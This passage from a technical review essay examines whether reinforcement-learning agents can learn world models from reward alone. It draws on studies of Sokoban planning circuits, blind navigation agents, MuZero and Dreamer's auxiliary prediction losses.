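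The best evidence that collapse does harm comes from their attempt to prevent it. They added ten extra outputs to the network and trained them to stay close to scaled-up copies of what the untrained network would have produced. Across 57 Atari games, this improved on ordinary Rainbow overall, mostly in games where Rainbow had done badly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a simpler agent had earned no reward throughout training. With the extra outputs, that agent overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million frames, even though it still explored only by making occasional random moves. The extra outputs slowed progress in a few games, including *Asteroids*.

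This result also suggests that a lack of information in the reward is not the only obstacle to learning. The targets for the extra outputs came from a randomly initialised network, so they contained no information about how the game worked. The agents improved because their networks stayed able to learn from the rewards they found. Some of the difficulty of sparse-reward tasks may therefore come from a fault in how networks learn.

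These experiments are several years old, and the problem may be smaller in bigger networks. In a separate test, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 30 sets of random targets, one after another, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Smaller networks got worse at learning new targets, but those with around a million parameters got better.

Networks trained by prediction can also collapse. LeCun tells Manyika that a network trained to predict its own abstract summaries can make the task trivial by giving every input the same summary. Designers have to add something to the training to prevent this. Bootstrapping has a similar weakness, since in both cases the network helps produce the targets it learns from.

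### Estimates from language models

The bit count matters in practice for language models, because developers train them first to predict text and then, with reward, to solve problems. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits early in prediction training and about 3 bits for most of it. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and the reward depends only on whether its answer is right, that reward provides less than 1 bit in total. For the longest tasks at the time, reward provided less than 1 bit per million tokens. By these estimates, prediction provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reward does.

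Thinking Machines gives a more careful argument for the limit of about one bit. The update in a simple policy-gradient method is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends on what the model wrote, and the number measures how much better or worse than expected the result was. Given everything the model has done so far, only the number depends on how answers are rewarded, so the update can't carry more information about the reward than the number does. The number carries one bit if it has two equally likely values, and zero bits if the model always fails.

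The company tested a consequence of this. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, so the outcomes could supply at most about 320,000 bits. The model learned as well when training changed only an add-on with 3 million parameters as when training could change every parameter. The result fits the estimate but does not test it closely, because the add-on could store about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times what the outcomes could supply.

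The limit also applies less well to the maze than to a language model solving a mathematics problem. The result of each of the language model's actions is predictable, because every token it writes is added to the text. It has to learn which answers earn reward, while the maze agent also has to learn where its moves lead. The maze agent's observations affect the direction of the update, so a successful episode might teach it something about walls and doors as well as reward. Thinking Machines says that the limit may hold only for policy-gradient algorithms, and that agents that learn to predict observations could learn more from each episode.

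All these figures measure how much information reaches the learner, so they are upper limits on what a network absorbs, which may be much less. They also treat all bits as equally valuable. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges, a model nearly always benefits from knowing whether it succeeded at its task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

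This difference in value helps explain why training with reward works so well on language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the bit count but notes that reward can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. It adds that training a model to imitate its own successful answers, token by token, works less well than rewarding it for them, even though imitation supplies many more bits. It suggests this is because most of the bits in prediction are irrelevant to success at the task and act as noise.

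The same thing could happen in the maze, where a key drawn with 9 pixels takes up about 0.2% of a 64-by-64 image. A network could predict every other pixel correctly and still fail to represent the key, which the agent needs to reach the exit. A single bit about success can therefore be more useful than thousands of bits about the walls. But that bit is a noisy signal about the agent's individual choices, because one success after 60 moves does not show which moves mattered.

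A few bits of relevant information can teach an agent much more when its network already has suitable features. Suppose learning to predict has given the network 1,024 features, one of which indicates whether the agent holds the key. Picking out that feature takes 10 bits, which ten episodes could in principle supply if success and failure were equally likely in each. An agent that starts without any features has to learn the feature as well. LeCun's objection is strongest for that agent, especially when it rarely succeeds and learns only from final outcomes.

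*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* similarly argues that reward can make small, precise changes to a capable model but cannot teach language from scratch. It also argues that earlier agents needed millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games, and gained little from larger networks, because reward gave them too few bits of information. That is plausible, but the experiments by Lyle and colleagues suggest that representation collapse also contributed.

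The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suspects that the shortage of information in reward mainly limits an agent's breadth. Reward has produced superhuman players of individual games, but DeepMind found that training an agent on one Atari game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another. If the same holds in richer environments, reward alone could produce very capable specialists without producing general intelligence. The Atari evidence doesn't settle this, because no Atari game is nearly as varied as the environments the hypothesis is about.

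## What agents trained on reward alone have learned

Several agents trained on reward, without any prediction loss, have learned more about the consequences of their actions than would be expected if reward carried too little information to teach an agent how its world works. Researchers have found, for example, a planner in an agent that plays a puzzle game and maps in agents that cannot see. How far each case supports the sole-signal reading depends on how sparse the reward was, how much experience the agent needed, what its designers built in, and whether anyone showed that the structure inside the agent causes its behaviour.

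### A puzzle agent with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a model-free agent on 900,000 of these levels. Their co-author Silver later led the 2021 paper.

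The agent earned +10 for completing a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for every step. A perfect 30-step solution therefore earns 13.7 before discounting. This reward is much less sparse than one given only for completing the level. The points for individual boxes mark partial progress, as a reward for picking up the key would in the maze. They can also mislead the agent, because pushing a box onto a target for the nearest +1 may block the other boxes.

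The designers chose a network that suits the puzzle, though they did not build in the rules, a world model or a search procedure. The network keeps a separate memory for each square of the grid and applies the same weights everywhere, so what it learns about pushing a box in one place works in another. It also runs its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

Guez and colleagues tested this agent and several others on new levels:

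| Agent | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent agent with a memory for each square | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | 14% | 96% |
| I2A, which simulates moves with an explicit model | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without the grid layout | 5% | 74% |

The best agent had no explicit model, which counts against the view that an agent needs one to do well at such puzzles. But a billion steps is at least 8.3 million attempts, since each lasts at most 120 steps. The poor result for the network without the grid layout also shows that success depended partly on having the right architecture.

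Training on a wider variety of levels also helped. Agents trained on only 1,000 levels had a lower success rate, even on those levels, than agents trained on 900,000 had on theirs. Guez and colleagues think a large collection provides a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones. This fits the 2021 paper's emphasis on rich environments, although here variety seems to help by making early success more likely.

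The agent also behaved like a planner. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven. When the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the network without the grid layout did not improve. Guez and colleagues defined planning by such behaviour, so their results could not rule out that the agent had learned a set of rules that only looks like planning.

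### Reading and editing the agent's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of the same design for 250 million steps and examined its internal activity. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

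Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square and had 160 adjustable weights, so it was too simple to solve the puzzle itself. Probes given the board instead of these numbers did far worse, so the network must have computed much of the answer.

When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often for several boxes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet. It can save a lot of computation. Suppose a box can continue in three ways after each push and the target is ten pushes away. A search from the box alone may have to consider 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes, while two searches of five pushes each consider only 486 in total.

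The routes also changed when there was a problem with them. In some levels, the arrows first traced a short route that would not work, then a longer one that would. In others, the arrows swapped the targets of two boxes. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted its later actions more and more accurately.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these plans by editing them. Each probe had identified a pattern of activity that stood for an answer such as "left" or "never". Adding that pattern to a square's memory should make the network represent that answer there. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the "never" pattern on the short route and a pattern for a direction along the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long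 route.

They tested edits to the agent's planned path on 200 levels and edits to a box's planned path on 200. Edits to the agent's path succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones. This is strong evidence that the plans affect behaviour, although all the levels were variations on 50 simple designs.

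The timing of the plans' appearance supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues examined the agent after every million steps of early training. It began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

### Harder levels and the search inside the network

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) independently trained a similar agent and tested it on difficult standard levels. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing a box's planned direction changed its movement as intended in 49% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Many of the failures came from edits that would have left a box stuck.

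Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7% of cases, far fewer than in the hand-made levels. This is probably because the agent's planned path controls its movement only when it is not pushing a box, and the plan for the box controls it the rest of the time.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1 in this version of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Those plans were also worse to begin with, so they had more room to improve. But in a separate test, when the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. This supports the idea that the agent circles to gain time to plan, even though nobody had rewarded it for thinking before acting.

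Other tests were evidence against the idea that the agent searches. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a value attached to each possible plan. The thinking time a level needed was also not clearly related to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several complete plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

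In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), most of them from the same team, traced the process through the network's weights. They found that certain numbers in each square's memory represent a box's future movement in a particular direction. Some weights copy high activity from one square to the next in that direction, which extends the route to where a push would take the box. These weights contain part of a world model because they represent how an action changes the box's position.

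Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same weights carry this activity back along the route, erasing the last few moves and letting another route take over. If two routes remain, the more active one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

They also erased the information stored in the 59 channels, or sets of numbers, that represent routes, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had the same route-extending weights and competition between routes.

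These findings weaken the earlier doubts about search. The network develops several possible routes and chooses between them before acting, so it does plan, though in a crude way suited to this game. It does not seem to calculate how much reward each route would earn, and it favours short routes largely because they connect a box to a target sooner. Whether this planning gives it an objective of its own is a separate question.

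Its planning also has limits. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of the 2024 network that chooses moves so that it could handle larger boards. The modified network solved long but simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 and failed on anything larger, however long it had to plan. In the 2025 work, they got an agent to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times stronger, which suggests that long plans had been fading before they were complete.

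In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) had teams of language-model agents re-examine the original case. They gave the teams a trained Sokoban agent but no internet access, and asked whether the agent planned. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings Du and Chung had listed from the 2025 paper by Bush and colleagues. The teams did best on findings that probes could detect and worse on how plans form and affect behaviour, and they missed that the agent searches both forward and backward.

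This was a new analysis of an existing agent, so it does not show that another training run would produce a planner. The language models' training data may have included descriptions of the original work. Recall alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, because other research systems using the same models recovered less than 20% of the findings. Chung worked on both papers, so the check was not fully independent.

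The Sokoban results are the best evidence so far for the sole-signal reading, because a network trained with reward learned to plan without a prediction loss or a built-in search. They also support the learning claim, but only for a small world that the agent could see completely. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent that played a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a ResNet that played Sokoban, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

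### Maps in agents that cannot see

The Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, so it never needs to remember where the walls are. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that do need to remember them. The agents moved through digital copies of real houses towards a point such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start". They had no vision, hearing or touch, and received only the location of the goal, their own position and heading, their last action, and whether they were close to the goal.

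The designers used a general-purpose memory with no spatial layout, so this agent had less built in than the Sokoban agent. But the reward was very dense. At every step, the agent earned the reduction in its shortest walking distance to the goal, in metres, minus 0.001. If it stopped within 0.2 metres of the goal, it earned another 2.5. A 0.25-metre step along the shortest route therefore earned 0.249, and walking into a wall lost the agent 0.001. An agent that started 10 metres away and arrived after 200 steps collected about 12.3 before discounting.

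The simulator calculated those distances from the true floor plan, so a step straight towards the goal could earn a negative reward if it led into a dead end. In effect, the reward gave the agent a hint about the layout at each of about 2 billion training steps. The agent received no reward during testing, so it could not use these hints to find its way around a new house. But the experiment doesn't show that rewarding the agent only for reaching the goal would have been enough.

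The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in new houses. They mostly followed walls, and they detected collisions from not having moved as expected. A simple classifier could predict from an agent's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether its last action had caused a collision.

Wijmans and colleagues scored the agents on efficiency, where 100% means always reaching the goal by the shortest route. The blind agents scored 62.9%. A hand-written wall-following program scored 46%, even though the researchers told it whether to turn left or right at each wall.

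To see what the agents remembered, the researchers gave one agent's final memory to a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories, and sent it on the same journey. The second agent scored 85.0%, only 13 points more than when it started with an empty memory, so the memory accounted for only part of the improvement. The second agent cut out the first one's detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never visited. The memory helped just as much on the return journey, which would be harder to explain if it were only a list of moves.

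The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its drawings overlapped with the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for drawings from an untrained agent's memory. The maps were therefore rough, and some of the detail came from what the drawing network had learned about typical houses.

The causal evidence is good but less specific than in Sokoban. Agents that could remember only the current step almost never reached the goal, and performance improved as memory length increased, up to about 1,000 steps. The agents therefore needed their memories, and the transplant shows that those memories contained useful spatial information. But these tests do not show what would happen if someone moved a single wall in an agent's internal map. The existence of a map also does not show that the agent compares possible routes before it moves.

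Whether an agent forms a map seems to depend on the task and on the agent's senses. When the researchers trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes, so it succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one. For agents with a depth camera, the evidence was mixed. Floor plans drawn from a trained agent's memory scored slightly worse on overlap than those from an untrained agent's (40.1% against 42.9%), but they scored better on another measure. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight makes simpler solutions possible. Two agents can therefore have similar success rates even if one needs a detailed internal map and the other perhaps does not.

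### What AlphaZero learned from its own search

AlphaZero's network learned from more than its sparse reward, the result of each game. The program plays millions of games against itself, and before each move it explores possible continuations using the game's rules and Monte Carlo tree search, both supplied by its programmers.

For each position, the network predicts which moves are promising and who will win. The search uses the first prediction to decide which moves to try and the second to judge the resulting positions. It returns most often to the moves that turn out well. Training then adjusts the network to predict the winner of the game and how often the search tried each move.

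Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move wins a piece and uses 60 of its 100 simulations to explore it. Training will push the network's probability for that move towards 60%. This happens for every position, including those in games the program loses. In Go, a player has up to 362 options, counting a pass, so a 200-move game can supply up to 72,400 target probabilities for the network to learn from, along with a single game result.

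AlphaZero is weaker evidence for the sole-signal reading than the 2021 paper suggests, because the rules gave it a perfect world model and it never had to learn the consequences of its actions. Its search used that model to produce detailed guidance at every move. AlphaZero arguably still fits the reading, because its choice of moves ultimately depends on predictions of who will win.

The same problem affects studies of what the network knows about chess. Bush and colleagues, who used simple probes to find concepts in a Sokoban agent, cite McGrath and colleagues' study of how AlphaZero acquires chess knowledge as an example of the same method. A concept such as a threat to the king could help the network predict the winner, imitate the search, or both. Finding the concept with a probe does not show which kind of training produced it, or whether the network uses it to choose moves. AlphaZero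 did not need programmers to label chess concepts, but the Sokoban agent is a better test of what reward can do without a supplied model.

### A model trained on rewards, values and search results

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, has to learn its own model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. One part of the network turns the current observation into an internal summary. Another takes that summary and a possible action and predicts the next summary and the reward expected from the action. A third predicts the value of each summary and the best moves from it. MuZero then searches through these predicted futures much as AlphaZero searches through real positions.

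During training, the network starts from a real situation and imagines the actions that the agent went on to take. At each imagined step, training compares three predictions with what happened or what the search found:

- the predicted reward with the reward the agent received
- the predicted value with the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what would follow
- the predicted policy with how often the search tried each action

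MuZero's model is never trained to predict observations. In the maze, it would benefit from representing the key but not the pattern on the floor tiles. MuZero therefore shows that an agent can learn a usable model from reward and quantities estimated using reward, although programmers wrote the search and designed the network to contain a model.

A MuZero agent's learned model is reliable mainly for the actions the agent usually takes. Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks that give fairly frequent rewards: balancing a pole on a cart (100,000 training steps), landing a spacecraft (1 million) and playing the Atari game *Breakout* (500,000). They then compared the rewards the models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions brought.

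The predictions were very accurate over one or two steps but got worse over longer sequences, even for the agent's own behaviour. They were also worse for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate at predicting how well the same agents' later policies would do. This limits how much planning can help, because search cannot find a better policy if the model wrongly predicts that the policy will do badly.

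He and colleagues tested this by removing the learned policy that normally guides the search. They also replaced the value network with random simulated play, so that the results would depend mainly on the model. Search with MuZero's model then worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the spacecraft task and *Breakout*. When they restored the policy's guidance, search did better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in *Breakout*. The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model makes smaller errors.

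Removing the value network makes this a harsh test. The full MuZero did substantially better with search than without it throughout training, though it is less clear how much of that benefit comes from the model. But He and colleagues suspect that the model's main contribution may be to help the network represent values and policies. They also cite Hamrick and colleagues, who found that MuZero's search mostly helps during training, by providing better data and targets, and adds little in most tasks afterward.

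These experiments used three fairly simple tasks, so they don't show how accurate MuZero's models are in Go or chess. But their results are consistent with the idea that an agent with one reward needs to know only what helps it earn that reward. He and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce observations might generalise better when experience is limited, because it would have a richer signal to learn from, but they leave that comparison for future work.

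## What prediction losses add, and whether they are the real source of world models

The Sokoban planner and MuZero's model show that an agent can learn about consequences without predicting observations. But reward may be a bad way to train an agent's beliefs, and most of the knowledge in other world models may come from prediction. The theoretical objection to training beliefs with reward is that it can push them towards what is pleasant instead of what is true.

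### Wishful thinking

Byrnes makes this objection in *Reward Is Not Enough* with a thought experiment about a camper called Ned. A designer gives Ned's brain one learning rule: when something very bad happens, change every connection in whatever direction makes it less likely to happen again. Ned wakes in the outback to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes camping less appealing, as the designer intended. It also makes Ned less likely to open his eyes at the next scuttling sound, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

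Byrnes credits the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski with a way to avoid this. In actor-critic learning, one part of an agent chooses actions and another judges them. Demski describes the first as an "instrumental" part that learns to get more reward, and the second as an "epistemic" part that learns to be accurate and isn't rewarded for good news.

Reward over many nights would correct some of Ned's mistakes. Suppose he gets a reward of −1 for the fright of seeing a spider, and −10 if a spider he missed bites him. If each missed spider has a 50% chance of biting him, missing one gives him −5 on average, so a learner that maximises its total reward will keep its eyesight. If the chance is only 5%, missing one gives him −0.5 on average, and the learner does better by not seeing spiders. Reward therefore corrects a false belief only if the belief loses the agent more reward than it saves.

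The comfort in this example arises because Ned's fright depends on his own perception. In the maze, the environment computes the reward, and an agent that mistakes a locked door for an open one gets no closer to the exit. Wishful thinking is mainly a danger for agents that calculate their own reward from what they perceive, as animals do.

Reward can also distort beliefs by fitting them to the stakes of one task. Suppose Ned loses 10 points if he stays put near a spider and 1 point if he jumps up for nothing. He should jump whenever the chance of a spider is above 1 in 11. If reward alone trains a "spider" signal in his brain, the signal may fire at every shape with a 10% chance of being a spider. The signal would then be a good alarm but useless for counting spiders. A prediction loss would push the signal for those shapes towards 10%, an estimate he could use for both purposes.

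This objection weakens the sole-signal reading less than it first appears. The critic in an actor-critic agent can learn from reward alone, yet it belongs to Demski's epistemic part, because training corrects its estimates whether they are too high or too low and so doesn't favor optimism. However, the critic learns only how much reward lies ahead. Two squares on opposite sides of the exit can have the same value, although an agent needs to move in opposite directions from them to reach it.

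### Early tests of extra losses

Researchers can measure what an extra loss adds by training the same agent with and without it. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, began with A3C, a standard agent that learns from reward and value estimates. They gave its network three more tasks:

- learning which actions would most change the pixels in each of 400 small patches of the image
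- predicting from three frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero
- extra practice at estimating values, using recent recordings

Rewards were rare, so the researchers chose examples for the second task so that half of them led to a reward. The new agent, UNREAL, averaged 87% of an expert human's score on 13 levels of a three-dimensional game called Labyrinth, compared with 54% for A3C. It also reached A3C's best score in about a tenth of the steps. These figures come from the best few runs of each agent in a search over training settings.

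UNREAL often fits neither side's account well. Its pixel task uses a signal other than the environment's reward, which conflicts with the sole-signal reading, but none of its three tasks is to predict observations. Jaderberg and colleagues tested observation prediction separately on three navigation levels. Learning to control changes in the pixels worked better than predicting the changes, which worked better than reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning, but the agent ended with a lower score than plain A3C. The researchers suspect that the network concentrated on irrelevant parts of the image because rewarding objects were rarely in view.

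In *Loss is its own Reward* (2016), Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues tested something closer to LeCun's proposal that prediction should train most of a network. They recorded 100,000 steps of random play in each of six Atari games and trained networks on the recordings before any reinforcement learning. The networks learned to spot a frame swapped with one from a nearby moment, to infer which actions the player had taken, and to predict the sign of the reward. The researchers then trained each network as an A3C agent for 60 million updates.

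Practice on all three tasks made learning 2.7 times as efficient over the first 10 million updates, but only 1.3 times as efficient over the whole run. Final scores were 99% to 111% of what agents starting from random weights achieved. Practice on a single task was less reliable. Agents that had practised only on swapped frames finished *Breakout* with 37% of the usual score, and those that had practised only one form of image reconstruction finished *BeamRider* with 51%.

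Shelhamer and colleagues also examined what agents had learned from reward alone. They froze these agents' features and trained a classifier on them to spot the swapped frame, a task where guessing is right 25% of the time. In four of the six games, the classifier was at most 43% as accurate as a network trained specifically for the task, so it was right at most 43% of the time. In *Pong* it was 91% as accurate, and in *Breakout* it did better than the specialised network. The agents evidently learned much more about the order of events from reward in some games than in others. The classifier used only the layer from which the agent chose its actions, so earlier layers may have contained more information.

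MuZero is a more direct test because its world model learns only from rewards, values and the results of search. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that these signals are too weak to train the model when experience is limited. Its version of MuZero, EfficientZero, adds a consistency loss, which compares the internal summary the model predicts will follow an action with the summary the network computes from the next real observation. This gives the model at least a few hundred numbers to match at every step.

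After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero averaged 194% of human performance on a standard set of Atari games, with a median of 109%. It also included two other improvements to MuZero, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the consistency loss. Ye and colleagues report that the loss was critical in most environments with images and little data. An earlier study by de Vries and colleagues found that a similar loss had mixed effects in two simple environments without images. In *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025), removing a comparable loss from a different world model significantly lowered scores in most of the five Atari games tested, but not in *Kung Fu Master*.

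### Which signal trains Dreamer's world model

Prediction plays a much larger part in DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. An encoder compresses each image into a short code. A network with a memory then predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions. A decoder reconstructs the image from the code and the memory, and two smaller networks use the same inputs to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

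DreamerV3 combines three losses in training. The first penalises errors in predicting the image, the reward and the end of the episode. The second trains the network to predict the next code. The third, which has a tenth of the weight, makes the codes themselves easier to predict. On its own, the third loss would favour giving every image the same code. The first loss counteracts this because the decoder needs informative codes to reconstruct the image. DreamerV3 also ignores the second and third losses once they fall below about 1.44 bits.

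DreamerV3 trains an actor and a critic on sequences of up to 16 steps that its world model generates. In the real environment, the agent follows the actor's choices without planning ahead.

DreamerV3 did better than specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for every task. In *Minecraft*, it earned rewards for 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. All ten agents found a diamond within 100 million steps without using human data, and the model-free agents trained for comparison never did. However, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, reports that the agents obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. The comparison with model-free agents does not isolate the effect of prediction, because the agents differ in many other ways.

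In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner and colleagues tested how much different training errors contribute to performance by blocking gradients, which specify how to change each weight to reduce an error. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the reward and value errors or the reconstruction errors from changing the network's internal representation. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, though the reward and value gradients improved it further on some of the tasks.

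*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) reports exact scores for the same experiment on the previous version, DreamerV2, which trained on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames each. In the table, a score of 1 would mean matching the human world record in every game. Rainbow and IQN are model-free agents with no reconstruction loss.

| Agent | Average score |
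|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 0.25 |
| DreamerV2 without reward gradients | 0.24 |
| DreamerV2 without image gradients | 0.01 |
| IQN | 0.21 |
| Rainbow | 0.17 |

Blocking the image gradients in DreamerV2 lowered its score in 51 games and raised it in three. Blocking the reward gradients lowered it in 22 and raised it in 15, with the rest tied. DreamerV2 clearly learned its representation mostly from image reconstruction. Reward was still necessary because the actor and critic used predicted rewards to learn what to do, even when the reward gradients were blocked.

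The score of 0.01 is a poor measure of how much an agent can learn from reward, since Rainbow and IQN scored about twenty times as much without reconstructing images. DreamerV2's design probably explains much of this gap. Its value estimates never change the representation, so without image gradients the representation is trained only on immediate rewards, the ends of episodes and the predictability of its own codes. The test on DreamerV3 is fairer because it keeps the value gradients.

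MuZero's results are further evidence that reconstruction is not essential. On a similar measure over 57 Atari games, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports 34% for MuZero and 38% for DreamerV3, although MuZero used far more computing power. Reconstruction is the main source of Dreamer's world model, but other agents can score nearly as well without it.

A prediction loss doesn't have to involve pixels, either. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, replaced DreamerV3's image reconstruction with a loss for predicting a summary of the next observation. They tested the new agent in Crafter, a simplified version of *Minecraft*, with a score that gives extra weight to rare achievements. After a million steps, it scored 16.2%, about the same as ordinary DreamerV3's 14.5%. With neither the reconstruction loss nor the new one, the score fell to 3.2%. With the new loss but with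 reward gradients blocked, it was 12.7%, so both signals helped but prediction helped more. However, the new agent collected less total reward than DreamerV3 (9.8 against 11.7).

### What prediction can leave out

A model can predict images accurately and still miss a detail the agent needs. The main exception to DreamerV2's good results was *Video Pinball*, and Hafner and colleagues suspect the reason is that the ball occupies a single pixel. One pixel is about 0.02% of the 64-by-64 image the decoder has to reproduce, so leaving it out hardly affects the reconstruction loss, even though the agent needs to see the ball to play well.

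Predicting summaries does not necessarily solve this problem. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) studied robot planners that look for actions whose predicted outcome has a summary close to that of a goal image. In one task, the robot had to stack blocks and finish with its hand within 2 cm of a target position. Estimates of the hand's position from four models' summaries were typically off by 2.1 to 4.0 cm, depending on the model. The planner compares only summaries, so it may be unable to tell a successful plan from one that narrowly misses the target.

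They then trained one of the models to include the quantities that define success, here the positions of the hand and the block. Over 2,000 trials, the success rate at stacking rose from 30.1% to about 35%. Similar training added about 3.5 percentage points in two other tasks. In a fourth task, which involved a coffee machine, training on both the hand and the coffee pod made no significant difference, while training on the pod alone added 3.9 points. These results come from one training run per model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

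Missing information was only part of the problem. Training on the hand's position alone reduced the reading error to 0.14 cm but did not make the robot better at stacking. Hara and Suzuki also cite earlier studies in which better video prediction did not lead to more successful plans.

This supports the McGill slides' argument that a learner needs a goal to direct its attention, because the researchers chose what to add by looking at the definition of success. But the training targets were measured positions, which contain far more information than a reward for success, so the experiment does not show that reward would have taught the model the same thing.

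Irrelevant visual detail, such as a moving background, can also mislead a purely predictive model. *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) tested agents on six simulated robot tasks with videos playing behind the robot. The agents learned to summarize each image internally and to predict the next summary and the next reward. Removing the summary prediction lowered performance only slightly. Without the reward prediction, the network started to give every image the same summary, and performance fell sharply.

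Tomar and colleagues tried to prevent this collapse with a contrastive loss, which trains the network to distinguish the true next summary from false ones. That helped, but the agents still did much worse than those that predicted reward. Predicting reward seems to have both prevented collapse and helped the network learn which parts of the image mattered.

Reward prediction could also be too narrow. Performance fell when the researchers used a simpler reward predictor attached directly to the summary. They suggest that the reward for moving may depend only on the robot's centre of mass, while choosing the right action requires the angles and speeds of all its joints. A network that keeps only what predicts the next reward would then discard the information about the joints.

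### How to trace a world model to its source

Reward can affect what a world model learns even when reward gradients never reach it, because reward influences what the agent does and therefore what it sees. An agent that pursues the exit in the maze spends more time around keys and doors, so its world model trains on more examples of doors opening. Researchers could separate this effect from that of the training loss by training every network on the same recordings.

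Another option is to let something other than the task reward guide exploration. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes a version of Dreamer in which one policy explores using rewards the agent generates itself, while a separate policy learns the task. During this stage, the task reward changes neither the world model nor the exploring policy. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap go further with Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* purely from existing recordings. The agent's pursuit of reward did not determine the model's training data, although the people or programs that made the recordings may have been pursuing their own goals.

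A good test in the shuffled maze would use one network design and one set of recordings. Researchers would train one copy on reward and value estimates, one on prediction and one on both, and leave a fourth untrained. They would need to tune the settings separately for each copy, as Jaderberg and colleagues did when they compared losses. Otherwise, a copy might fail only because its settings suited a different loss.

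The researchers would then use probes to check whether each network represented where the door was and whether the agent held the key. The untrained copy would show how much a probe could find in a network that had learned nothing. Finally, they would edit the representation, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plans. If changing "no key" to "key" made the agent turn back towards the door, that would be good evidence that the information affected its choices. The Dreamer and EfficientZero comparisons mostly measure scores, which do not show which facts about the environment a network learned from each signal.

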